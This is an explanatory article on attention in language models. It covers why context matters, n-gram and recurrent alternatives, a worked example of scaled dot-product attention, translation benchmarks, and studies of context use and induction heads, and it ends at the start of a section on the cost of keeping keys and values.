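# Attention and context in language models: why it was adopted, and what its weights say about a model's decisions

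## Why words need context, and how attention supplies it

Attention is a method neural networks use to represent what each word means in its context. For each word, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers representing that meaning) as a weighted combination of vectors from the words around it. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 to aid machine translation networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, a network built around attention that became the standard design for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers still disagree about whether a model needs attention to use context or could rely on a kind of memory that needs less computation, and about whether attention weights show what a model based a decision on.

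A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the twelve words of one German title in the textbook make 27 tokens. Treating each word as one token does no harm in short English sentences. The text before the next token can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and any of it may be relevant to the prediction.

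### What context has to settle

Word sense is the familiar example. In "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", from the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "bank" means the edge of the water. The reader can't tell this from the word "bank" alone and relies on "pond", nine words earlier.

Pronouns are harder than a word like "bank" because the context has to identify one particular earlier phrase, not just the general topic. The same draft compares "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with a version that ends in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first version and the road in the second. The deciding word comes after the pronoun, so someone who has read only as far as "it" cannot yet know which is meant.

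Grammar also depends on context. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, although the noun right before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. The verb still has to agree with "keys" when more words separate them, as in "the keys to the old wooden cabinet in the hall are". So a language model needs some way to carry specific facts about particular earlier words over a distance that isn't known in advance.

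### Counting word sequences

The simplest language models are n-gram models, which count sequences of n words (n-grams) to estimate the probability of a word from the n−1 words before it. In a bigram model, where n = 2, the probability of "want" after "i" is the number of times "i want" occurs divided by the number of times "i" occurs. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example from a small corpus of 9,332 sentences put to a system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley. In that corpus, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, which gives an estimated probability of 0.33.

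Ideally, a language model would predict each word from everything that came before it. But people keep producing new sentences, and even the entire web contains too few copies of most long sequences to give reliable counts. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last n − 1 words. The verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be plural to agree with "keys", but a bigram model uses only "cabinet", which favours a singular verb. The context includes "keys" only when n is at least 5, and adding an adjective before "cabinet" raises that to 6.

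The number of possible sequences grows rapidly with n. The restaurant corpus has a vocabulary of 1,446 words, which allows about two million bigrams and more than six quadrillion five-word sequences. Most never occur in any corpus. Jurafsky and Martin tabulate the bigrams of eight words chosen because they go together, and even there most of the counts are zero. The standard remedies move some probability to unseen sequences, or fall back on a shorter sequence when the longer one has no count. Falling back discards context exactly where the context is unusual. The infini-gram project of 2024 removed the practical limit on n with a data structure that can look up sequences of any length in a corpus of five trillion tokens, but a history that nobody has written before still has a count of zero.

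Counting also has a weakness that more storage can't fix. A corpus may contain "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers", and then the raw probability estimate for the phrase is zero. An n-gram model doesn't represent similarity between words, so its counts for "river bank" don't help it estimate the probability of "canal bank".

### One vector for each word

Word vectors add a measure of similarity between words. Methods such as word2vec learn a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors for "river" and "canal" end up close together, and what a model learns about one word partly carries over to the other.

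These vectors are static: "bank" has the same one everywhere. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives an approximate formula for what such a vector contains, derived from a simplified statistical model of how text arises:

v(bank) ≈ p₁ · v(bank, finance) + p₂ · v(bank, river) + p₃ · v(bank, seat)

The three vectors on the right are hypothetical vectors for single senses, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of each sense in the corpus, which sum to 1. The static vector is a frequency-weighted average, so a frequent sense can outweigh a rare one. For a word2vec model, *sense2vec* (2015) lists the nearest neighbours of "bank" as "banks" (similarity 0.72), "banking" (0.67), "hsbc" (0.60) and "citibank" (0.59). For "apple", it lists "iphone", "ipad", "microsoft" and "ipod". None of these neighbours reflects the river sense of "bank" or the fruit sense of "apple".

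Averaging the static vectors of all the words in a sentence is a crude way to bring context back in. The average moves "bank" towards water when "river" is present, but in a twenty-word sentence "river" contributes one twentieth of the result, the same as "the". Averaging also ignores order, so a sentence and a scrambled version of it have the same average. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate how much order matters to a language model with the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk", which becomes gibberish when its words are scrambled.

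Better weights help with the first of these problems. *A Simple Approach to Learn Polysemous Word Embeddings* (2017) computes a vector for "bank" in a given sentence as a weighted sum of its neighbours' static vectors. Each neighbour's weight depends on how often it occurs with "bank" in a large corpus, relative to how common the two words are. In "I must stop by the bank for a quick withdrawal", "withdrawal" therefore counts for much more than "must", and the vector for "bank" moves towards financial terms. This method is close in form to attention, but it still ignores word order, and its weights don't depend on the rest of the sentence. The weight between "it" and "chicken" comes from a fixed table, so it is the same whether the sentence ends in "tired" or "wide".

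### Reading in order into a fixed-size state

Recurrent neural networks take order seriously. Such a network reads one word at a time and keeps a vector, its hidden state, which it updates at each step. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) writes the update as

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and f is a function that the network learns. There is no window. In principle "keys" can leave a trace in the state that survives until the verb arrives, however many words intervene. And since the state at "bank" depends on whether "river" or "savings" came before, a recurrent network does produce a contextual representation, a vector for a token that depends on the surrounding text.

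Recurrent networks have three weaknesses. The first is that the state has a fixed size, such as 512 numbers, whether the network has read five words or fifty thousand. Everything the network may need later has to fit, and each update has to keep or overwrite details before the network has read the words that make them relevant. The second is the vanishing gradient problem. A network learns by tracing its errors back through the computation, and in a recurrent network the trace passes through every intermediate step. If each step shrinks the signal by a tenth, only about 0.003% of it remains after a hundred steps, which is too little for the network to learn that a word a hundred places back mattered. The third is that computing hₜ requires hₜ₋₁, so the network has to work through a training text one token at a time, while modern hardware is fast mainly at doing many calculations at once.

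The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in the 1990s, eases the training problem by adding gates. At each step, the network computes these gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new material to write. With a gate near 1, a fact and its training signal can persist over many steps. LSTMs were the standard tool for long sequences until 2017, but they still compress the text into a fixed-size memory and read it in order.

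### Attention step by step

Attention again uses a weighted sum, with weights that the network computes anew for every token in every text. The simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin use as a first sketch, scores two tokens by the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Similar vectors give a high score. A token would therefore mostly give weight to itself, because it usually resembles itself more than anything else. The score is also the same in both directions, even though "it" depends on "chicken" for its meaning more than "chicken" depends on "it".

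The full version therefore multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices of learned numbers to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To compute a token's new vector, the network compares that token's query with the other tokens' keys. The value is what each token contributes to the sum. For a token at position i in a left-to-right model, the computation is as follows.

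1. Take the query qᵢ of the current token, and the keys kⱼ and values vⱼ of all tokens up to and including it.
2. Compute a score for each of these tokens: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key.
3. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over the same tokens.
4. Add up the values, each multiplied by its weight: outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

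The softmax makes every weight positive and the weights sum to 1, so each one is a share of the total. It also exaggerates differences between scores. A score that is higher by 1 gives a weight about 2.7 times as large, and a score higher by 2 gives one about 7.4 times as large.

Attention divides its scores by √dₖ to limit that exaggeration. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. With the dₖ of 64 that Vaswani and colleagues used, scores would typically vary by about 8 in either direction. The softmax turns a gap of 8 between two scores into a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, so one token would get nearly all the weight. The softmax would then barely react to small changes in the scores, leaving very small gradients for training. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these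 small gradients were why unscaled dot products did worse with long keys, and the scaling is still used.

### A worked example: "bank" after "river" and after "savings"

Suppose a network is computing the vector for "bank" in "the river bank". For simplicity, each value here has two entries, where the first represents the edge of a body of water and the second represents money. Real values are much longer, and their entries seldom have such clear meanings. The value of "bank" is (0.5, 0.5), which weights both senses equally. Suppose the dot products of the query of "bank" with the keys of "the", "river" and "bank" are 0, 16 and 8. With dₖ = 64, the scaled scores are 0, 2 and 1.

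| Token | Scaled score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| river | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| bank | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.12, 0.12) |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (0.79, 0.12) |

The output, about (0.79, 0.12), leans strongly towards water. If "savings" replaces "river", with the same score of 2 but the value (0, 1), the weights stay at 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and the output becomes about (0.12, 0.79). Equal scores are a reasonable assumption if the network has learned to look for the noun that modifies "bank", since both words fill that role. The word "bank" gets a different contextual representation in each case, although its static vector is the same.

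A plain average of the three values in the river phrase gives (0.50, 0.17), which also favors the right meaning. The difference between the two methods grows with the length of the phrase. With nine more filler words, each with a score of 0 and a value of (0, 0), the plain average falls to about (0.13, 0.04), while attention still gives about (0.44, 0.07). Filler words dilute attention too, because each takes a small share of the weight, but the network can learn larger scores to reduce this effect. With a score of 6 instead of 2, "river" would hold 97 percent of the weight even among the fillers.

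### Only earlier tokens

A model that generates text left to right computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. During generation, later tokens do not exist yet. During training the whole text is available, so the network needs a mask to prevent it from reading the next token instead of predicting it. For each position, the mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. Every position in a training text can then serve as a separate prediction exercise, and the hardware can process them all at the same time.

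A GPT model computes the vector at each word from that word and the ones before it, a limit that popular explanations of contextual vectors tend to skip. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the sentences "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money" and "The swimmer sat on the river bank", and explains that models such as BERT and GPT compute the vector for "bank" from surrounding words such as "withdraw" and "money" or "river" and "swimmer". This is right for BERT, a 2018 model that reads the whole sentence in both directions and does not generate text left to right. For a GPT model it is right only for the river sentence, because in the other sentence "withdraw" and "money" come after "bank" and cannot affect its vector. The model has to resolve the meaning at later positions, where the queries of later tokens can draw on "bank" and "withdraw" together. Similarly, in the sentence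 about the chicken and the road, the word that settles what "it" refers to comes after "it". Jurafsky and Martin show a simplified picture of the weights at "it", with high shares for both "chicken" and "road", which is reasonable because either could still be the referent at that point.

### Heads, layers and the rest of the network

With only one set of weights per token, attention produces a single weighted sum that blends different kinds of information. For example, a verb following "The keys to the cabinet" should be plural because of "keys", while the choice of verb may depend on "cabinet". Transformers therefore run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Each token's vector had 512 entries, and each head used queries, keys and values with 64 entries.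 The network joins the eight outputs end to end into a 512-entry vector and multiplies it by another learned matrix. Because the heads are small, together they require about as much computation as a single full-sized head.

Attention by itself also ignores word order, as a plain average does. If two earlier words swap places and their keys and values move with them, the sum for the current token doesn't change. Vaswani and colleagues fixed this by adding to each token's input vector a second vector that encodes the token's position, built from sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Position vectors learned in training gave nearly identical results.

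A transformer stacks many layers, from 12 to 96 or more in the models that Jurafsky and Martin have in view. The clearest way to picture the stack is as one running vector per token, called the residual stream. It starts out as the token's static vector. Each attention layer reads the running vectors, computes its output and adds that output to the stream; nothing replaces what was there before. Between the attention layers sit feed-forward layers, which do the same for each token on its own:

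FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward layer multiplies a token's running vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, sets every negative entry to zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant vector. In the original transformer, the intermediate vector had 2,048 entries, four times as many as the running vector. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn the last token's running vector into probabilities for the next token.

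Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward layers then transform the information each token has received. In the original model, each layer of the encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, has about one million learned numbers in its attention matrices and about two million in its feed-forward matrices.

Stacking layers also lets information travel in stages. In one layer, "bank" gets the water sense from "river". In the next, a later word can get that sense from "bank" without giving any weight to "river".

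The vectors that such a stack produces separate the senses of a word. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) took the vector of "bank" in "he went to a bank to get more money" and looked up the six nearest word vectors from other sentences. Those sentences were about a safety deposit box, a robbery and a branch of PNC Bank, among others. For "she swam close to the bank of the river", the neighbours came from sentences about a canal, a canoe and a stream. Two hand-picked sentences are more an illustration than a test, though the separation held when the search included more neighbours. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) plotted many occurrences of "bank", labelled with senses from a dictionary-like inventory. The inventory makes finer distinctions than the textbook example, separating a financial institution from the building that houses it, and a long ridge from sloping land beside water.

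### Two questions about the mechanism

ELMo, a model from 2018, produced contextual vectors with recurrent networks (LSTMs), so this evidence doesn't show that such vectors require attention. "River" and "bank" are adjacent, and a recurrent network can easily carry one fact across one step. The case for attention has to rest on harder tasks, such as carrying many details over long distances with no way to tell in advance which will matter.

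Softmax attention, the standard kind described above, takes a lot of memory and computation on long texts, which is the reason to look for an alternative. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and compares each new query with all the keys. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that makes about five billion comparisons in each head of each layer. A fixed-size state takes the same amount of computation to update at the last token as at the first. Newer designs known as linear attention use such a state again, but train much faster than the old recurrent networks did. So the first question is whether handling context requires looking back at the text itself, or whether a good enough summary of it will do.

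The second question is whether attention weights show what decided a model's output. For every token, attention produces a list of shares over the text, and these look like a record of what mattered. Vaswani and colleagues suggested, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and reported that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentences. The worked example partly supports them. The weight of 0.67 falls on "river", the word that decides the sense. Without it, the remaining scores of 0 and 1 give an output of about (0.37, 0.37), a tie between water and money. But the weights were identical in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", while the outputs were opposite because the values differed. Someone shown only the weights could identify the deciding word but not which sense it favoured. The example also has only one head, one layer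 and three tokens. In a full model, dozens of layers of heads and feed-forward computations come between a weight and the word the model produces, and only experiments can show whether the weights still point to what decided the output.

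## The case for letting a model look back at every earlier word

Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks because those networks translated long sentences badly. In a typical neural translation system of 2014, an encoder read the source sentence word by word and packed it into one fixed-size vector. A decoder then wrote the translation one word at a time, using that vector and the words it had already written.

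### Translation without the single vector

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this one vector was a bottleneck. Their system instead keeps a vector for every source word. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one left to right and one right to left, and their joined states at word j form a vector hⱼ that describes the word and its surroundings. To write the i-th word of the translation, the decoder takes these steps.

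1. Score every source word: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ), where sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's hidden state and a is a small feed-forward network that learns along with the rest of the system.
2. Turn the scores into weights αᵢⱼ with a softmax.
3. Add up the source vectors by weight: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ.
4. Predict the next word from cᵢ, the hidden state and the previous word of the translation.

The decoder gets a new summary of the source sentence for each word it produces. The transformer later replaced the small scoring network with a dot product and split the two roles of hⱼ between a key, used for matching, and a value, which supplies the content.

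Bahdanau and colleagues compared the two designs on translation from English to French. They trained each on the same 348 million words, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with sentences of up to 50. They then scored each system's translations of 3,003 new sentences with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. With training sentences of up to 30 words, the single-vector system scored 13.9 and the attention system 21.5. With up to 50 words, the scores were 17.8 and 26.8.

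The single-vector system's score fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline at 50 words or more. The attention system trained only on shorter sentences also beat the single-vector system trained on sentences of up to 50 words. One test sentence, about a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, ends with "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The single-vector system translated the first part correctly but turned the ending into French for "based on his state of health". The attention system translated the whole sentence correctly.

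The comparison is flawed because the attention system also had the second, right-to-left encoder, which may account for some of the gain. But the extra encoder doesn't explain very well why the gap widened with length. More training doesn't explain it either, because the attention system completed fewer training updates than the single-vector system (288,000 versus 600,000) in about the same number of hours on the same type of processor.

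Attention made each training update slower because it needs a score for every pair of source and target words. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but thought it might be an obstacle in other tasks.

### Attention without recurrence

By 2017 most leading translation systems used attention between the two languages, but their encoders and decoders were usually still recurrent. Vaswani and colleagues replaced the recurrence with self-attention in the transformer, so that words also attend to other words in their own sentence. To justify the change, they compared types of layer on the amount of computation, the number of operations that have to run one after another, and the longest path a signal has to travel between two words.

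| Layer type | Computation per layer | Operations in sequence | Longest path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | O(n² · d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n · d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k · n · d²) | O(1) | O(logₖ n) |
| Self-attention within a neighbourhood | O(r · n · d) | O(1) | O(n/r) |

Here n is the number of tokens and d is the number of entries in each token's vector. O(n) means a quantity grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means it doesn't grow with n at all. A convolutional layer computes each token's vector from a window of k neighbours, so combining information from distant words takes several layers. The last row describes attention restricted to r nearby tokens.

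The argument about context rests on the path column. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, Google's announcement of the design, illustrates it with "I arrived at the bank after crossing the…", where the meaning of "bank" depends on whether the next word is "road" or "river". A recurrent network has to carry information across each word between "bank" and "river". A self-attention layer connects the two words in one step, and would still do so if a hundred words separated them. Short paths also reduce the vanishing gradient problem.

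By the figures in the computation column, self-attention needs less computation than recurrence only for short texts. With d = 512 and a sentence of 50 tokens, n² · d is about 1.3 million and n · d² is about 13 million, so self-attention needs about a tenth as much. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens self-attention needs almost 200 times as much. Vaswani and colleagues had sentences in mind, and proposed the restricted version for very long inputs.

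The remaining column concerns speed. Of these layers, only the recurrent one has to process a training text in order. Self-attention mostly loses this speed advantage when the model generates text, since a transformer also has to produce one token before it can compute the next.

The translation results were strong. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-German and English-to-French translation, and the estimated number of arithmetic operations needed to train each system. An ensemble combines several separately trained models.

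| System | German | French | Operations, German | Operations, French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMT, recurrent with attention | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, convolutional with attention | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

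On German, the big transformer beat Google's recurrent system, GNMT, by 3.8 points with the same amount of computation. On French, it beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of the computation. The base model did worse than the older systems on French but took far less computation to train. The table compares self-attention with other ways of processing the words within each language. It doesn't test whether attention is necessary, because all of these systems used attention between the source sentence and the translation.

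### Better context or faster training

The papers contain two reasons for adopting attention, better handling of context and faster training, though people often give only the first. The emphasis on each differs between papers. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted the decoder to have access to details that a single vector would lose. They didn't offer attention as a way to train faster, and in their experiment it slowed training down.

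Vaswani and colleagues stressed speed. Their introduction describes sequential computation as the fundamental constraint of recurrent models, and they reported training the base transformer in twelve hours on eight graphics processors. They listed shorter paths between distant words last among their three reasons for self-attention. Uszkoreit's announcement gives both context and speed as motives. It uses the "bank" example to illustrate context and claims that the design speeds up training by up to ten times on hardware built for parallel work.

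The motives lead to different expectations. If short paths matter most, a transformer should beat a recurrent network trained on the same data, and its lead should grow with the distance between the words involved. If the main advantage is speed, the lead could shrink or vanish once both networks have had the same training, and the transformer would do better in practice because the same budget allows a larger model or more text. BLEU can't separate these possibilities because it combines everything that affects a translation into one score.

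### Agreement and word senses

Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Why Self-Attention?*, pointed out that the argument about path length was purely theoretical, and tested it. They gave translation systems pairs of translations, identical except for an error in one of them, and counted how often a system assigned the correct version the higher probability. To test subject-verb agreement, they changed the number of a German verb, so that "Plan" (singular) went with "werden" (plural) instead of "wird". Their accuracy figures cover cases where more than ten words separate subject and verb.

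The word-sense test paired each correct translation with wrong ones that mistranslated an ambiguous German noun. "Schlange", for example, can mean a snake or a line of people, so where the correct English word was "line", the wrong versions had "snake" or "serpent". A system had to rank the correct translation above all the wrong ones, of which there were 3.5 on average in the English set.

The original systems differed in more than recurrence, since the transformer also had several attention layers, multiple heads and extra feed-forward layers. After publication, Tang and colleagues trained new recurrent networks with these parts added, to make the systems as similar as possible. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in both rounds.

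| Test | Recurrent, original | Transformer, original | Recurrent, matched | Transformer, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement over more than ten words | 95.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Word senses, German to English | 84.0 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| Word senses, German to French | 72.2 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

The agreement results don't support the path-length argument. The matched recurrent network did about as well as the transformer. In the original round, a deeper recurrent network from another toolkit equalled or beat the transformer once the distance reached 13 words. Convolutional networks, which also have shorter paths than recurrent ones, did clearly worse than both, scoring 84.9 percent in the original round.

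The transformer still did better on word senses, but matching the models' other parts cut its lead from 6.3 points to 1.0 for English and from 4.5 to 0.9 for French. Tang and colleagues took the remaining lead as confirmation that transformers are better at extracting meaning. A lead of about one point is weak evidence for that, and most of the original lead evidently came from parts that a recurrent network can also have.

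Tang and colleagues also looked into an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which transformers did worse than LSTMs at agreement. With a small training set and similarly small networks, a transformer with two heads got 71.9 percent right, one with eight heads got 75.3 percent, and a recurrent network got 77.7 percent. Tang and colleagues suggested that with few heads, nearby words can crowd out distant ones. In that case, the direct path to a distant word would help little because the weight on it would be too small.

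All of these systems, including the recurrent ones, could look back at the source sentence while translating, so the experiment doesn't contradict Bahdanau and colleagues' finding about the single vector. It suggests that, over the length of a sentence, speed was a better reason than context to adopt self-attention.

### Context from both sides

In 2018 two models, ELMo and BERT, made contextual representations standard in language processing. Until then, systems usually started with a fixed vector for each word and had to learn the effects of context separately for each task, often from a small set of labelled examples. ELMo and BERT learned to represent words in context from large amounts of ordinary text, and developers could reuse the trained models across tasks.

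ELMo consists of two LSTM language models. One predicts each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. A word's vector joins the states of the two networks, drawn from all their layers. *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing* (2019) gives the combination as

ELMoₖ = γ Σⱼ sⱼ hⱼ,ₖ

where hⱼ,ₖ is the vector of word k in layer j, the weights sⱼ sum to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task learns its own sⱼ and γ. This is useful because the layers hold different information: the first LSTM layer is better for identifying parts of speech and the second for word senses. Adding these vectors to existing systems improved every task in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced ELMo, and removed up to 20 percent of the remaining errors.

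ELMo's forward and backward networks don't exchange information while they process a sentence. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide", the forward network has processed both possible referents when it reaches "it", but not "wide". The backward network reaches "it" after processing "wide" but before either noun. Only the system that receives the joined vector can combine information about the nouns with information about "wide".

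Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) designed BERT, a transformer encoder, to use the words on both sides of each word in every layer. One layer can bring "wide" into the vector of "it", and the next can use the result to favour "road" over "chicken". Such a model can't learn by predicting the next word, since that word is already in its input. Instead, some of the words are hidden during training, and the model learns to predict them from the rest.

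BERT raised the score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 7.7 points to 80.5. It also raised the score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 5.1 points to 83.1. But BERT differed from ELMo in its training task as well as in its use of attention. Developers also usually retrained all of BERT for each task, but used ELMo's vectors as extra input to another model. The scores therefore can't show how much of the gain came from attention.

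Google's 2017 announcement had already shown why context on both sides matters for translation. Uszkoreit presented two English sentences, one where "it" refers to an animal and one where "it" refers to a street. The French words for "animal" and "street" have different genders, so a translator has to know what "it" refers to in order to choose the pronoun. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, but Google Translate at the time did not.

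The announcement also showed the weights of one of the eight heads between the fifth and sixth encoder layers. For "it", this head gave more weight to "animal" in one sentence and to "street" in the other. This shows that the encoder can distinguish the two cases, though researchers dispute whether such weights explain the translation. We also can't judge how often the model gets pronouns right from one pair of sentences that the developers chose themselves.

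### How far back LSTMs used a text

A single sentence gives a model relatively little to remember. The case for letting it look back at every earlier word is stronger for longer texts, where a fixed-size state has to hold much more information.

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied two versions of an LSTM language model without attention, one trained on newspaper articles and the other on Wikipedia. After training them normally, they deleted, shuffled or replaced parts of the preceding text and used perplexity to measure how much worse the predictions became. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

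Deleting everything more than about 150 tokens back in the news articles, or 250 in Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only 1 percent. So the LSTM used roughly 200 tokens of context, far more than a sentence. This range hardly changed when Khandelwal and colleagues varied the size of the network, including its hidden state, which suggests that the hidden state's capacity wasn't the only limit. The last ten tokens were enough to predict words such as "the", but predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200.

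The LSTM used distant text less precisely than nearby text. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with words from elsewhere did. The model apparently retained which words had occurred, or at least what the text was about, but not the order of the words.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how well the LSTM predicted words that had already appeared in the text. In the news articles, if a word had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting its earlier occurrences raised perplexity on that word by almost 9 percent. If it had appeared only further back, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12 percent. The LSTM could repeat a recent word, but it predicted an older one mostly from the general topic.

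Adding a neural cache, which lets a model look back at earlier text, improved predictions of words that had already appeared. The cache stores the hidden state at earlier positions together with the word that came next. It compares the current state with the stored ones by a dot product, much as attention compares a query with keys, and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. Without the cache, perplexity on words that had appeared only in distant text was 28 percent higher for the news articles and 53 percent higher for Wikipedia. For words in the nearby text, it was 22 and 32 percent higher. The cache made predictions worse when the next word hadn't appeared before, because it still raised the probability of earlier words.

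This is better evidence for looking back than the translation scores, because Khandelwal and colleagues added the cache to the same LSTM and could see which words it helped predict. The tests that deleted or shuffled text are less certain because the model had never trained on damaged text, so they may overstate how much it depended on what was missing.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same collection of web pages, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at each position. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. Near the start of a stretch, where there was little to look back at, LSTMs did as well as transformers. The LSTMs stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving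 to the end of the stretch.

These results fit together, because if an LSTM uses text more than 50 tokens back mainly to identify the topic, another few hundred tokens on the same topic won't help it much. The results also fit what Tang and colleagues found, since nearly all sentences fall within the range of lengths where LSTMs did well. The contextual argument for attention was weak for single sentences but much stronger for long passages.

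Comparing the losses doesn't show why they differ, and the comparison covers only the LSTMs of that time. Newer recurrent designs have larger states and train differently. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that larger transformers' predictions improved faster as the preceding text grew longer, and suggested that these models were getting better at recognizing patterns quickly. Later work found one way transformers do this.

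### Continuing a pattern: induction heads

If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", a likely continuation is "sat on the mat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism in transformers that makes this prediction by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers, and "induction head" usually refers to the later one.

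1. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer puts most of its weight on the token just before, "cat". It adds information about "cat" to the running vector of "sat", which now represents both the word "sat" and the fact that "cat" preceded it. The same head does this for every token in the text.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "cat". The first "sat" has such a key and gets a high score.
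3. The value of "sat" carries the identity of the word. The head adds this to the running vector of the second "cat", which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.
4. Once the model has written "sat", the same steps lead to "on", and so on through the phrase.

The mechanism needs the early head because, without it, the key of "sat" would contain nothing about "cat". A query looking for "cat" could still find the earlier "cat", but the mask prevents that token's vector from containing what came next.

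The match can be very selective. If "sat" has a scaled score of 10 and 999 other tokens have scores of 0, "sat" gets about 96 percent of the weight, however far back it is. Among 100,000 tokens, the same score would give it about 18 percent, so in a longer text the matching token needs a larger lead in score to get the same weight.

An induction head takes patterns from the current text, whereas an n-gram model relies on counts from a training corpus. An induction head can therefore complete a name the author invented, as long as the name has already appeared once in the text. The neural cache gave LSTMs a similar lookup, but researchers had to add it by hand, while transformers learn induction heads during training. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers learn them more slowly when the training texts are longer.

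*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models rely on induction heads. The models had to predict artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the sequence itself. The experimenters switched off all the induction heads by setting their outputs to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers) then did no better than chance, while one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop wasn't just a result of damaging the network.

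Natural text is less regular than these sequences. "New" may precede "York" in one sentence and "Orleans" in the next, and a head that matched only the previous word would find both. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes the broader claim that induction heads contribute much of a large model's general ability to learn from its context, even when no literal phrase repeats. The experiment with artificial sequences supports the narrower claim that models use the heads to continue patterns.

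To predict "sat" after a second "cat", a recurrent network would have to keep the pair "cat sat" in its fixed-size state, along with thousands of other pairs that might be needed later. A transformer can look up what followed the first "cat" when the second one appears.

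## The case that a simpler mechanism can carry context

A transformer can look up what followed the first "cat" only because it has kept a key and a value for every token so far. Researchers who work on alternatives argue that most predictions don't need a complete record, and that the memory and computation it requires grow too fast as the text gets longer. Some experiments also suggest that transformers depend less than people assumed on computing new attention weights for each text.

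### The cost of keeping every key and value

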